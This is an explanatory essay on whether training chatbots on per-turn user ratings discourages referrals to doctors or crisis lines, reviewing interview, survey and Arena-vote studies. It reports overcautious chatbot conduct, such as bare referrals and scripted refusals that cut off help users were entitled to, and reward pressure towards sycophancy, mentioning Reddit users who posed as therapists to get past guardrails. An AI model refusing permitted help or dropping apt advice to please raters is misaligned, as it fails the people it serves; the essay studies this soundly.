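# Do per-turn user ratings penalise chatbots for referring people to professionals?

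## Ratings, rewards and referrals: what the question is

Companies that make chatbots such as ChatGPT ask users to judge single replies. Users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply, or choose between two replies shown side by side, and some companies have used these ratings to train later versions. Many people also talk to chatbots about their mental health, and a good reply to them may include advice to see a therapist or doctor, or to ring a crisis line. People do not always like that advice. If they rate it poorly, training on those ratings could make the chatbot give it less often, even if nobody at the company wanted that or was trying to keep users in the chat. Most of the evidence on whether this happens comes from studies of chatbots declining to help, which is slightly different from referring someone to a professional, so the terms need some care.

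Suppose a user writes: "I've felt low for about a month. I get through work and then lie on the sofa all evening. How do I snap out of it?"

A chatbot could answer that it cannot help with mental health concerns and that the user should speak to a doctor or therapist. This is a bare referral, because the referral replaces the help the user asked for. Or it could say that a month of this sounds wearing, suggest one small plan for tomorrow evening, ask how the user is sleeping, and add that low mood lasting this long is worth taking to a doctor. This is a referral with help. It could also give the same reply without the sentence about the doctor, which is help with no referral.

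A referral is advice to contact a person or service outside the chat. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) use a similarly broad definition that includes a trusted friend as well as a clinician or a crisis line. Referrals to professionals matter most for ratings.

A refusal is a reply that declines the request, whether or not it points the user elsewhere. The bare referral above is therefore both a refusal and a referral, while "I can't talk about that" is only a refusal. The referral with help is not a refusal. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed mental health professionals and people who use chatbots for mental health support. They define refusal more broadly, as any reply that does not engage with the request in the way the user would expect from the context, including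 a gentle change of subject. They also found that many refusals end with a generic recommendation to seek professional help, so refusals and referrals often overlap in practice. One man they interviewed was chatting about how alcohol tired him more as he got older when the chatbot told him that it could not give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor.

OpenAI (2025) treats bare referrals as a fault in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. In one example, a user says they might kill themselves. In the reply that OpenAI marks as a violation, the model first says it isn't a therapist and encourages the user to find one, then names a suicide hotline. The approved reply also gives crisis numbers, but first acknowledges what the user is feeling. In a milder example, a user gets dizzy on standing up, and the approved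 reply explains the likely cause, suggests standing up more slowly and then says when to see a doctor. These examples show how OpenAI wants its models to behave, not how they actually behave. But they do show that a chatbot could replace bare referrals with referrals that come with help and be no worse by OpenAI's own standard.

A per-turn rating is a user's immediate judgement of one of these replies (a turn is one message in the conversation). The rating penalty is how much lower users rate a reply because it contains a referral, other things equal. It is hard to keep other things equal. If users prefer the sympathetic reply to the bare referral, they may only be objecting to the bare referral's lack of help. Comparing the two sympathetic replies is more informative because they differ only by one sentence about a doctor.

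### From a click to a change in the model

Developers first train a language model to predict text from a very large collection, a stage called pre-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next stages for ChatGPT. OpenAI trains the model to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models, and then uses reinforcement learning. In that stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

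The scores come from reward signals, which are numbers that training pushes the model to raise. OpenAI uses several, each with its own weight, to measure things such as whether an answer is correct and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec and whether users like it. For the low-mood message, the model might write some replies that mention a doctor and some that do not. If the replies without the doctor score a little higher across this and many similar prompts, the model will drift towards leaving the doctor out, even if no one has written a rule against referrals.

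People cannot score every reply during training, so developers usually build a reward model. They collect human judgements of past replies, train a second model to predict those judgements, and use its predictions as the reward signal. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe a reward model that Meta trained on users' heart emoji reactions to replies from its Meta AI chatbot. Each of the million training examples contained a reply, up to ten preceding turns of the conversation, and a label for whether the user had left a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages had a heart, so the team raised the share of examples with hearts to 10% of the training data.

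The labelling matters for referrals. In Meta's data a zero meant only that no heart had arrived, so replies that users hated and replies that they read without reacting went into the same class. A referral need not annoy anybody to score badly under such a scheme. It only has to attract fewer hearts than the alternative, and a sentence about seeing a doctor may well do that even when the reader thinks it perfectly sensible. (A reward model trained on thumbs-down clicks as well would have some way to separate dislike from indifference.)

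Paid annotators usually compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one, following written guidelines. Those guidelines can tell them to give credit for a well-judged referral, whereas users who click a thumb get no instructions. Annotators also aren't dealing with the problem described in the message, such as a low mood. Han and colleagues see this distance as a weakness because annotators' priorities may differ from users'. That criticism is fair for most requests, since users know best whether a recipe or a cover letter was any good. It is less convincing for referrals, because their value often depends on things the user doesn't yet know.

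User ratings can also influence a chatbot without entering its training. Before launch, OpenAI tests a new model on a small share of users (an A/B test) and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. It could therefore choose a model that refers people less often over one that refers them more, even if neither was trained on user ratings. Ratings could influence the model in both ways in April 2025, when OpenAI released and then withdrew a version of GPT-4o that it judged too eager to please.

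### Why leave retention out

A retention metric measures whether users keep chatting or come back, rather than whether they liked a reply. Companies that optimise for retention have a reason to avoid sending people elsewhere. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta's engineers worked to make the chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger more engaging. One signal they predicted was whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply. If a user closed the app to ring a doctor, that would have counted against the reply that referred them.

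A per-turn rating doesn't record how much the user goes on to use the chatbot. If training on ratings alone still discourages referrals, the cause must be how people react to the advice when they read it. Dropping every target for time spent in the product would then leave the pressure against referrals in place, and a company would need a different remedy.

Real companies seldom present the case in this pure form. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI denies measuring success by time spent or clicks, and adds that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also says it pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly. That is a retention metric, although OpenAI does not say in the post that it uses the metric as a reward in training.

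A reward made up only of ratings can also partly reflect a company's interest in retention, if the company chose those ratings because they track retention. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly for this reason. They compared how different kinds of feedback related to retention, which they defined as a user still being active between 8 and 14 days after their first day, and adjusted for how heavily people used the chatbot on that first day. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's share of thumbs-up feedback went with 5% higher odds of staying, and the same rise in thumbs-down feedback went with 7% lower odds. Hearts had the strongest positive link, at 8% higher odds. These figures do not show that a well-liked reply makes anyone return, since people who enjoy a chatbot may simply give more hearts.

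What raters are asked to judge also matters. Nie and colleagues found the signals from ordinary users too noisy to use as the main reward, so they took that reward from trained annotators, who compared replies one turn at a time and ranked them by how engaging they were. These judgements are per-turn, but they are poor evidence about what ratings do when engagement isn't the goal. Clearer evidence comes from people who were asked only which reply they preferred, or whether they liked it.

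### Three claims that need separate evidence

The worry about ratings and referrals runs together three claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

One claim is that users rate referrals lower in the moment. Testing it properly requires replies that offer equal help and differ only in the referral. Studies of refusals provide indirect evidence, because they can show that people dislike being turned away, which is relevant to bare referrals. But the man who was told to see a doctor about his drinks was both refused a conversation and given advice, and we cannot tell from his irritation how much each contributed.

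Another claim is that training on those ratings makes referrals rarer or weaker. I would count a referral as weaker if, for instance, the model vaguely remarks that talking to someone can help, where an earlier model would have suggested booking an appointment. This claim does not follow from the first, because ratings are usually one reward signal among several and the others may favour referrals. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* states that the company trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help, which in the United States means the 988 crisis line. Nepal and colleagues note that California law has also required companion chatbots, since January 2026, to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Such rules do not cover a month of low mood, so ratings probably have more influence on the reply in that case.

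A rating penalty could also lead training to improve referrals. If users mark down curt referrals but accept kind ones, the model can raise its score by being kinder while still giving the advice. Referrals could also decline even if users don't penalise them as such. Han and colleagues caution that their reward model, used alone, would give too much weight to a positive tone. It might score a sober sentence about seeing a doctor below a cheerful one for that reason alone.

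The remaining claim is that the lost referrals would have helped the user. This is the hardest to test because any benefit from a referral comes after the user has given the rating. Nepal and colleagues cite research in which only a minority of people who saw crisis line details while searching online about suicide went on to call. Programmes that encourage people to seek help have, on average, improved attitudes to seeking it without changing what people do. So a chatbot that refers people less often has not necessarily deprived anyone of treatment.

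There is still some reason to distrust people's immediate reactions. Tang and colleagues showed 53 people, 32 of them users and 21 mental health professionals, descriptions of chatbot refusals and asked how harmful or helpful each would be. On a seven-point scale with 4 as the midpoint, the average was 3.49 for the first minutes and hours and 4.07 for the days, weeks or months after. The difference is modest, concerns refusals in general, and reflects what people expected to happen, since nobody followed the users over time. However, one user said in an interview that he had been angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek assistance, but looking back he thought it had been right and wished he had listened earlier.

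A theoretical result supports the same conclusion. *RLHS* (2025) models a person who chooses between two courses of action after seeing some number of their later consequences. The larger the difference in value between the two, the more reliably the person picks the better one. As the person sees more consequences, the perceived difference in value approaches the true one. Ordinary feedback, given before any consequences have appeared, is the case where that number is zero. The theorem gives a general reason to prefer late judgements to early ones. It does not show whether early judgements undervalue referrals in particular, and they could just as well overvalue them, if a referral reassures people and then leads to a six-month waiting list.

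Someone also has to decide what serving the user means. OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026, and *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which the company criticises both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what someone really wants and acts on that. A thumbs-down on a referral may show that the user didn't need it, or only that he disliked it at the time. The man who had only been talking about drink and ageing would have been giving accurate feedback about a referral he did not need. The man who later came round to ChatGPT's advice could have clicked the same button while he was still angry. A reward model trained on the clicks would have received the same label from both.

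## What users dislike about being referred, and where clinicians disagree

A user who clicks thumbs-down on a referral may be objecting to its wording, to how badly it fits his situation, or to being referred at all. A low rating is mostly fair when the complaint is about wording or fit, for example when the referral is curt or tells the user to ring a crisis line he has just rung. But it is misleading if the referral was kind, apt and worth following, and the user marked it down only because he did not want to be sent elsewhere. How far ratings mislead depends on how often that happens.

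The fullest account of users' reasons comes from Tang and colleagues. Because they studied refusals, most of the complaints below are about bare referrals.

### How Tang and colleagues gathered the complaints

Tang and colleagues surveyed users and professionals in the United States over two weeks in August 2025. The 32 users had turned to chatbots for therapy-like conversations, coaching, companionship or advice about other people, but only 13 had encountered a refusal. The professionals included therapists, psychiatrists, psychologists and peer support specialists.

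On the survey's seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral, users rated the refusals 3.64 on average and professionals rated them 4.07. The survey is too small to show that the two groups really differ. Ratings varied widely within each group, with a standard deviation of 1.92 among users and 1.70 among professionals. If each person counts as one rating, the 0.43 difference between the averages is smaller than its standard error of about 0.5 (roughly, how much the difference would vary by chance alone). The groups also judged different scenarios, since users saw ones that matched their own use of chatbots and professionals saw a random selection.

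The scenarios probably made refusals look worse than they usually are. To find real cases, the researchers searched news coverage and mental health forums on Reddit for words such as "reject", "deny" and "stopped working". Of the 2,791 results, 18 were usable accounts, which the researchers condensed into seven scenarios. They acknowledge that people tend to post about bad experiences rather than good ones.

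The averages are therefore a poor guide to how often refusals upset people. The interviews are more useful because they show what upset them. Tang and colleagues interviewed six users and ten professionals for 40 to 60 minutes each. Six users are enough to show that a complaint exists, but not how common it is.

### Wording and the change of voice

One of the six, a woman who uses chatbots for company and to save her energy while managing a disability, had learned to spot what she called "boilerplate language" in paragraphs that otherwise seemed to carry on the conversation. She thought newer users might find these softened replies gentler, but she had come to prefer a flat refusal because she at least knew that something she had written had triggered it. Still, her first flat refusal had made her feel ashamed, and another woman thought such refusals sounded "corporate".

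Her dislike of softened replies suggests that a stock sentence about professional support may grate on users who have read it many times before, even when the rest of the reply is useful.

Other complaints were about a sudden loss of warmth. One man told Tang and colleagues that when ChatGPT would no longer talk to him, he felt he was losing a friend. The opening post of *Emotional Harm Through AI*, an undated thread on OpenAI's user forum, describes ChatGPT's tone going flat without warning after months of growing closeness. Another user in the thread compares the new voice to an unqualified substitute teacher. These posts do not mention referrals, but a scripted referral can bring the same change in tone.

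In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that could switch ChatGPT to another model for individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics, so a person who had been confiding in one model could get a reply from another mid-conversation. Willison (2025) reproduced a statement in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained the switching after what he called "strong reactions" from users.

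Low ratings for cold or formulaic referrals are useful feedback, since a developer can change the wording and keep the advice. The woman who disliked boilerplate had a better opinion of Replika, a companion chatbot, which apologised and said it was still learning how to talk about the topic. Its reply attributed the limit to the chatbot rather than to anything she had done. However, Tang and colleagues worry that rules such as California's encourage companies to use standard messages that are easy to defend legally, whether or not they suit the reader.

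The change in tone is harder to correct with per-turn ratings. Tang and colleagues argue that a refusal hurts partly because the chatbot's earlier replies had built a relationship. Suppose a user gives a thumbs-up to twenty warm replies and a thumbs-down to the next one, which suggests a therapist in a cooler tone. Training on those ratings would reinforce the warm replies and penalise only the referral, even though the contrast between them hurt the user.

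### Advice that does not fit the person

The man who was talking about drink and ageing when a chatbot told him to see a doctor also objected that the advice was obvious. He told the interviewers that he knew he could see a doctor and that he had a telephone. The reminder left him feeling "infantilized". He compared it to the label on headache tablets that says to see a doctor if the pain lasts more than three days, advice he thought almost nobody follows.

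Tang and colleagues found that users had often turned to chatbots because they distrusted professional care or could not get it, so a referral sent them back to something they had already ruled out. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night*, found similar reasons in a much larger sample of 177 posts and 9,924 comments about mental health conversations with ChatGPT, all from one Reddit forum in the year after ChatGPT's release. People described therapy they could not afford and waits of several months. One admitted to holding back in sessions for fear that the therapist would judge or report them.

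Jung and colleagues found many users saying that ChatGPT's answers on mental health had become more general as OpenAI tightened its restrictions, but they did not look separately at how people reacted to referrals. Some users avoided the general answers by telling ChatGPT that they were therapists with a client, or psychology students with homework. This makes later ratings hard to interpret, because a referral that might have suited the real person would look absurd as a reply to a student writing an essay.

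A referral can also arrive too late. Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024), in *It happened to be the perfect thing*, interviewed 19 people in eight countries who used chatbots for their mental health. One was a 24-year-old in the Czech Republic who had told a chatbot that she was depressed and did not know what to do next. It kept telling her to speak to a professional. She answered that she had already called the local crisis line, that it had not helped, and that this was why she was writing. The chatbot replied that it was only an AI and not as good as a living person, and they went round in a circle. (Nepal and colleagues have since tested what newer chatbots do when a user turns a referral down.)

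The woman with a disability feared that calling 988 could bring the police to her door for a welfare check. The service had checked her location once before. OpenAI's *Crisis helpline support in ChatGPT*, a help page, describes crisis lines as confidential and nonjudgmental, and advises people to look up how a particular service works. Her fear has some basis, since Tang and colleagues cite research showing that American crisis lines may trace the caller or involve the police when they detect an imminent risk. A referral that explained when this happens would serve her better than a phone number alone.

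Some people who receive crisis numbers are not in distress. Boucher (2024), in *real chat i just had with google gemini*, posted the reply he received after calling Google's chatbot worthless. The chatbot suggested a friend, a therapist or a counsellor, then listed crisis lines in the United States, Britain and Australia. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a similar problem in October 2025, when he wrote that the company's mental health restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable" for many users who had no mental health problems. He added that OpenAI could now safely relax the restrictions in most cases (quoted in Tom's Guide, *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI*).

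All these people could reasonably rate the reply lower, and a more suitable referral would solve the problem for most of them. The woman who avoided 988 liked the idea that a chatbot could find every resource in her city. OpenAI already trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to Samaritans if they are in the UK, and to an international directory of helplines if they are in most other countries.

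Ratings can encourage referrals that suit the user only if the conversation shows why a referral did not fit. A message about low mood seldom reveals whether the writer can pay for therapy. If people who cannot pay give low ratings to a suggestion to see a therapist, a reward model may learn to score that suggestion lower for everyone, including people who could have booked an appointment that week. Users who are sure they don't need a doctor may also be wrong, in which case their low ratings are poor evidence about the advice.

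### Objections to being referred at all

Matsakis (2023), in *Startups are using ChatGPT to meet soaring demand for chatbot therapy*, interviewed a 30-year-old called Mark (a pseudonym) who had relied on ChatGPT as his therapist for several months. He thought its advice was at least as good as a real therapist's. In the spring of 2023, it began refusing to discuss heavy subjects and encouraged him to turn to a professional or someone he trusted. He was disappointed, and other users were making the same complaint on social media. OpenAI told Matsakis that it had not recently changed its policy on mental health but had been adjusting how the model answered such prompts.

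Siddals and colleagues heard stronger reactions in interviews between January and March 2024. Most participants found that safety guardrails, such as scripted warnings and redirections to professionals, disrupted what otherwise felt like a safe place. An 18-year-old in Britain said that a rejection after showing strong emotion felt like losing "your last chance to talk to people". A 25-year-old American began censoring himself after the chatbot flagged one of his messages. These rejections were the closest any participant came to describing harm. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) calls the problem "abrupt refusal secondary harm", but the user reactions it describes match those in the interviews and should not count as further evidence.

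In nearly all these cases, the chatbot stopped helping when it referred the user to someone else, so users may have been disappointed mostly because they lost a listener.

Some users welcomed referrals that came with help. A 44-year-old American told Siddals and colleagues that Pi, a chatbot from Inflection, would encourage talking to the therapist "if things got too dark", and called the experience with Pi life-changing. Even the man who had felt infantilised told Tang and colleagues that a chatbot could give a kind of first aid and then help someone get to a doctor. Not all users think chatbots should take on this work. In *Why does OpenAI censor real human experiences?*, another undated thread on OpenAI's forum, one person argues that mental health is better left to humans for now.

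These interviews are good evidence that users will give low ratings to bare referrals, but much weaker evidence that they will do the same when a referral comes with help. They may also overstate how much a typical user would mind, because Siddals and colleagues advertised partly on chatbot forums and accepted only people who had held at least three long conversations with a chatbot about their mental health. People that attached to a chatbot have more to lose when it turns them away. Experiments in which people rate or vote on replies are a better guide to the size of the effect.

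The man who felt he was losing a friend was indignant at the time, because he thought friends talk about everything, but he later came to agree with ChatGPT's advice. He also said he was lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. His change of mind may have depended on having somewhere to go, in which case we can infer little from it about people who don't.

Other users' later judgements were less favourable to the chatbot. A younger man came to accept that the chatbot was only trying to be safe, "but I still felt like nobody could help me". One woman moved from ChatGPT to Gemini after several refusals. The woman who disliked boilerplate found it more troubling the longer she used chatbots.

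The survey's short-term and long-term ratings are consistent with these mixed findings. On average, participants expected the refusal to harm the user in the short term. They expected that harm to fade in the long term, but only to about the neutral point, so they did not expect the refusal to do the user much good. The averages combine ratings from users and professionals, so we can't tell whether users alone would have expected the same improvement.

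### Why sensible advice can still offend

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, apply an older theory of politeness to chatbot refusals. The theory uses "face" to mean the self-image a person claims in front of others. People want others to value that self-image (positive face), and they want to act without being imposed on (negative face). A refusal threatens both, because it rejects what the person hoped for and blocks what they were trying to do. Criticism makes the threat to positive face worse. Suggestions and offers, even helpful ones, threaten negative face.

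The theory fits the case of the man with the telephone well. Advice to see a doctor implied that he had not thought of it himself, and it gave him an errand when he had only wanted to talk. Both would be true however good the advice was. A kind reply can soften the implication, but a referral still gives the user something to do, usually more tiresome than typing another message. This gives some reason to expect a small rating penalty even for a referral that is well written and comes with help.

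Li and colleagues used the theory to classify how chatbots refuse. They sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and had another model, GPT-5.5, label the replies, after checking its labels against human ones on 100 examples. The models refused 77% of the time, and in 70% of those refusals they gave a moral reason, which places the blame on the person asking. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 apologised in 4% or fewer.

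Of the refusals in the study, those to prompts about suicide and self-harm were the most caring, but about 40% of them presented the request as wrong. Li and colleagues question whether these refusals should condemn the request at all, because people with suicidal thoughts may already feel ashamed.

Li and colleagues also noticed that an offer of help can be insulting. When one prompt asked where to stab someone to paralyse them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and added that a user thinking about harming others should speak to a mental health professional. They coded this as a show of concern, but point out that it also treats the request as a symptom. Gemini's response to Boucher was similar but much less justified, since he had only been rude to a chatbot.

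This study is about refusals of harmful requests, and the researchers did not ask any users how the replies felt. It gives a reason why a referral might offend someone who has written only about low mood, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

### The clinicians' case for referring anyway

The professionals Tang and colleagues interviewed generally supported referrals but knew that referrals could hurt. One therapist said that a chatbot that only gives a crisis number can make people feel that "the AI is hanging up on them". Another thought someone who already felt hopeless would take a refusal to mean that even the AI did not want to help. They still preferred the referral when someone was in crisis.

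Their main argument is based on doing no harm. Nobody can be sure how a distressed person will take a chatbot's words, so one professional thought it best "to just defer in that moment" to a human. Another added that a clinician in the room can watch the person and notice feelings that a chatbot would miss.

The uncertainty alone does not settle the matter, because a distressed person can also misread a referral, as the same professional conceded. The argument also depends on a chatbot's mistakes in a crisis being worse than the hurt of being sent elsewhere, and there is some evidence that they are. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a June 2026 review, cites a test of 29 commercially available chatbot agents in which none responded adequately to a crisis. *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health*, a 2025 review, reports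 that GPT-3.5 consistently underestimated suicide risk. That model is several generations old, and the clinicians' view of what a chatbot can perceive should be rechecked as the models improve.

Siddals and colleagues argue almost the opposite. Several of their participants had received meaningful support in a crisis as long as they did not trigger the guardrails. The researchers think this suggests that scripted redirections hold chatbots back when people need them most. The June 2026 review also mentions a study in which 3% of Replika users reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. Both findings rely on self-reports, and people whom a chatbot had failed badly would be less likely to appear in either study. Still, the findings show that a bare referral can take away something of value, and the clinicians have to account for that loss in their argument.

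Clinical practice also gives a reason not to treat a patient's immediate anger as a final judgment on a referral. One professional said in an interview that clients often get upset when their suicidal intent has to be reported to someone else. They feel that the professional has broken their trust, and they decide to say nothing more in future. The professional reports it anyway and then tries to repair the relationship. The interviewee doubted that an AI could repair it as well. A thumbs-down on a referral would record the anger before any repair had taken place.

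The case for putting referral first is strongest in an emergency and weaker for someone who has felt low for a month. Another of the professionals explained that clinicians assess suicide risk in steps, asking whether the person has a plan, intends to carry it out and has the means to do so. Concern and the level of intervention rise with each answer. Dr Whiteside, a clinician interviewed by Psychiatric Times (2025), similarly recommended that chatbots direct people towards human contact more firmly as their distress rises. In an acute crisis, Whiteside would have the chatbot offer to connect the user to 988 and suggest ways to lower stress while the user is on the line. Providing help alongside the referral in this way would answer much of the complaint about abandonment.

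OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how more than 170 mental health experts helped teach ChatGPT, among other things, to guide people towards professional care when appropriate. Clinicians' judgements can therefore shape the model alongside users' ratings, and clinicians and users would agree on several points. Both groups in Tang and colleagues' study wanted referrals that suited the person's circumstances. One therapist suggested asking which of two crisis services the user would be more likely to try, so that the person still had a choice.

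They are less likely to agree about repetition. Whiteside wants a chatbot to remind people every time that it is a machine and that real human connection matters. A user who talks to it every day would soon see that reminder as the kind of boilerplate that one of Tang and colleagues' interviewees had learned to recognise and resent.

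## How far ratings fall when a chatbot declines or redirects

Searches of PubMed and a large preprint archive found no experiment, in mental health or elsewhere in medicine, in which people rated the same reply with and without a referral. Nobody seems to have directly measured how much a referral lowers a reply's rating. The closest evidence is mostly about refusals, though a little of it covers replies that state a reservation and then help anyway.

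In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 write three replies to each of about 3,000 Reddit posts from people venting or asking for advice: one with no special instructions, one as a close friend and one as a licensed therapist. The friend's replies agreed more often with the poster's reading of events, while the therapist's more often offered a different one. Untrained raters found the versions about equally helpful and desirable, and noticed only 60% of the cases of agreement that two clinically trained raters had both identified. The same design could have tested referrals, but the study did not vary them. It does show that untrained raters can be indifferent to a difference that clinicians care about, so a single well-judged sentence suggesting a doctor might also leave a rating unchanged.

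Everyday votes between chatbots can't easily show how referrals affect ratings, because most replies about mental health already contain one. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) covers 35,055 replies from 41 models to written mental health cases and reports that 95% of the replies to patients and caregivers recommended consulting a professional. If two chatbots answer the low-mood message, both will probably mention a doctor, so a vote between them will depend on something else.

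### Votes on refusals in Chatbot Arena

The largest set of relevant ratings comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where a user types a message, receives replies from two models, and picks the better one or declares a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, all from conversations with a single user message. The votes are close to pure per-turn ratings because they record only which reply the user preferred.

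Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a language model to label the rest. The model agreed with his labels on 88% of the replies held back for testing. A reply counts as an ethical refusal if the chatbot declines because the request seems illegal, unsafe or inappropriate. It counts as a technical refusal if the chatbot declines because it lacks the ability or the information, as when someone asks for the current gold price. It counts as a disclaimer if the chatbot raises either kind of concern but still attempts the task.

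Under his labelling rules, a reply that did not address the task counted as a refusal even if it suggested an alternative, so "I can't help with this, please talk to a therapist" would have been one. It is less clear which kind of refusal it would have been. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) describes how gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, often answered people who disclosed a crisis by saying it was sorry but "I can't provide the help you need", then encouraging them in general terms to see a mental health professional. A labeller could take that as an admission of inability or as a safety measure, and voters treated these two kinds of refusal quite differently.

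| Type of reply | Wins, all comparisons | Wins against an ordinary reply | Adjusted change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply | 36% | – | – |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% | −37 points |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% | −21 points |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 27% | −7 points |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 25% | −10 points |

Ordinary replies won only 36% of the time because many comparisons ended in ties. The last column compares each type with an ordinary reply, after adjusting for the competing models, reply length and how closely the replies' wording matched the user's message.

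The penalty for refusing is large by any of these measures. The low win rate of refusals can't be simply because people with objectionable requests are hard to please, since both replies in a pair answered the same message. Models that refuse often might also write worse replies in general, but adjusting for the model should remove most of that effect.

Disclaimers are a better guide than refusals to how users rate referrals that come with help. Their 38% win rate is inflated because some of them were compared with refusals. Against ordinary replies, ethical disclaimers won 27% of the time, and their adjusted penalty was about a fifth of the penalty for an ethical refusal. So voters disliked the lack of an answer much more than a reservation attached to one.

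A disclaimer still differs from a referral. In one of Pasch's examples, a user asks for a betting formula, and the model says it does not encourage gambling before supplying some formulas. The disclaimer is slightly reproachful, which a suggestion to see a doctor about low mood need not be. But the user gets the formulas without having to do anything more, whereas someone referred to a doctor still has to book an appointment.

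### When a refusal loses by less

Voters were somewhat more forgiving when a refusal seemed justified. Pasch ran the messages that chatbots had refused on ethical grounds through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged 30% of them as harmful. Refusals of flagged messages won 11% of their comparisons, against 7% for the rest. Refusals of requests for help with illegal activity won 15%. The unflagged messages included jokes and questions about cheating in video games, where a refusal probably looked silly.

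It is hard to say how users would rate a refusal to respond to a message about low mood. The message isn't harmful, so a moderation tool would probably let it through, and users might rate a flat refusal as badly as a refusal to tell a joke. But they may accept caution about their health more readily than caution about a video game. Pasch's results by topic have no separate entry for self-harm, the category where a chatbot has the most obvious reason to refer someone elsewhere.

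Among ethical refusals, a one-standard-deviation increase in length went with a 9-point higher win rate. The same increase in how closely the refusal matched the user's message went with a gain of only 1.6 points. Pasch suggests that longer refusals do better because they give reasons or offer alternatives, but he measured only their length, so readers may simply have liked having more to read.

These votes also cover only chatbots from 2024 or earlier. Pasch searched for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" to find refusals to label by hand. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models have since almost stopped apologising when they refuse harmful requests. Users may mind the newer refusals more or less than the old ones, but we can't tell which from these data.

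### AI judges are more lenient, but only about some refusals

Developers often use one language model to judge another's replies because this is cheaper than asking people. In a companion study, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) gave the same Arena comparisons to two such judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B. Ethical refusals won 31% of the time with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama, compared with 8% with human voters.

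Those win rates exaggerate the disagreement between people and the AI judges, because the AI judges declared ties less often than people did. In comparisons involving an ethical refusal, people called a tie 41% of the time and GPT-4o 19%. The refusals lost about equally often, 51% of the time with people and 50% with GPT-4o. Ordinary replies also had a higher win rate with the AI judges, because fewer comparisons ended in ties.

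On the adjusted figures, which allow a fairer comparison, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with human voters, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o. (The human figure was 37 points in the other study, which also adjusted for the model that wrote the reply.) Llama and GPT-4o were therefore still more lenient than the human voters, and Pasch attributes this to the models having been trained to treat such refusals as responsible behaviour.

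The leniency did not extend to every cautious reply. GPT-4o penalised technical refusals by 20 points, the same as people did, and Llama penalised them by 29. Ethical disclaimers lost 6 points with people, 5 with GPT-4o and 11 with Llama. An AI judge might therefore be lenient towards a bare referral that cites safety but penalise one that says the chatbot can't help. These figures give no reason to expect it to favour a referral with help more than users would.

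### Softer ways of declining

Arena votes can't show which feature of a refusal people disliked, because nobody controlled how the refusals were written. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) controlled this by using prepared replies. They recruited 480 people in the United States and gave each of them eight requests to put to a chatbot, each with a harmless or harmful reason for asking. One request was for classic jokes, either for a coffee-table book or to rework into something offensive. Participants rated each reply immediately after reading it on several seven-point scales, including helpfulness, satisfaction and frustration. This produced 3,840 rated exchanges.

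The replies came in five styles. In a direct refusal, the chatbot said only that it could not answer, and in an explained refusal it added the reason. In a redirection, it declined but offered related information on a safer topic. Partial compliance gave general information without the specifics and did not mention the omission. Full compliance answered the question.

People liked full compliance best, followed by partial compliance, explained refusals, redirections and direct refusals. Explained refusals did only slightly better than redirections. On measures such as helpfulness and satisfaction, the gap between partial and full compliance was less than half the gap between direct refusal and full compliance.

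Redirection is the style closest to a bare referral. People rated it above a plain refusal, so when a chatbot is going to decline anyway, pointing to something useful seems to improve the rating. If referrals work the same way, adding one to a refusal would raise its rating, though the bare referral would still rate much lower than an answer. The resemblance is loose because these redirections offered more information from the chatbot itself, which takes less effort to use than a telephone number or a waiting list.

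Partial compliance and a referral with help both give the user something useful straight away. Being able to answer the question fully should help the referral's ratings, since partial compliance is deliberately vague. But the referral might also lose ratings because users will notice a suggestion to see a doctor, whereas they may not realise from a vague answer that the chatbot has held back.

Zheng and colleagues found that participants' reasons for asking had little overall effect on their ratings, and that how well the reply matched their expectations mattered far more. This fits Pasch's finding that a justified refusal gains only a few points. If referrals work the same way, good clinical grounds may raise their ratings only slightly unless the user expected one. But participants were acting out motives the researchers had given them, and someone pretending to want offensive jokes has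 nothing at stake in the answer.

Zheng and colleagues also scored the five styles with six models that can supply rewards in training, five dedicated reward models and GPT-4o acting as a judge. These often gave partial compliance the lowest score of any refusal style, although people had liked it best. When the request came with a harmful motive, several scored direct refusals highest. So reward model scores don't necessarily match users' preferences, and some of the models developers already use would push a chatbot towards blunter refusals. A reward model trained on users' clicks could score the styles differently.

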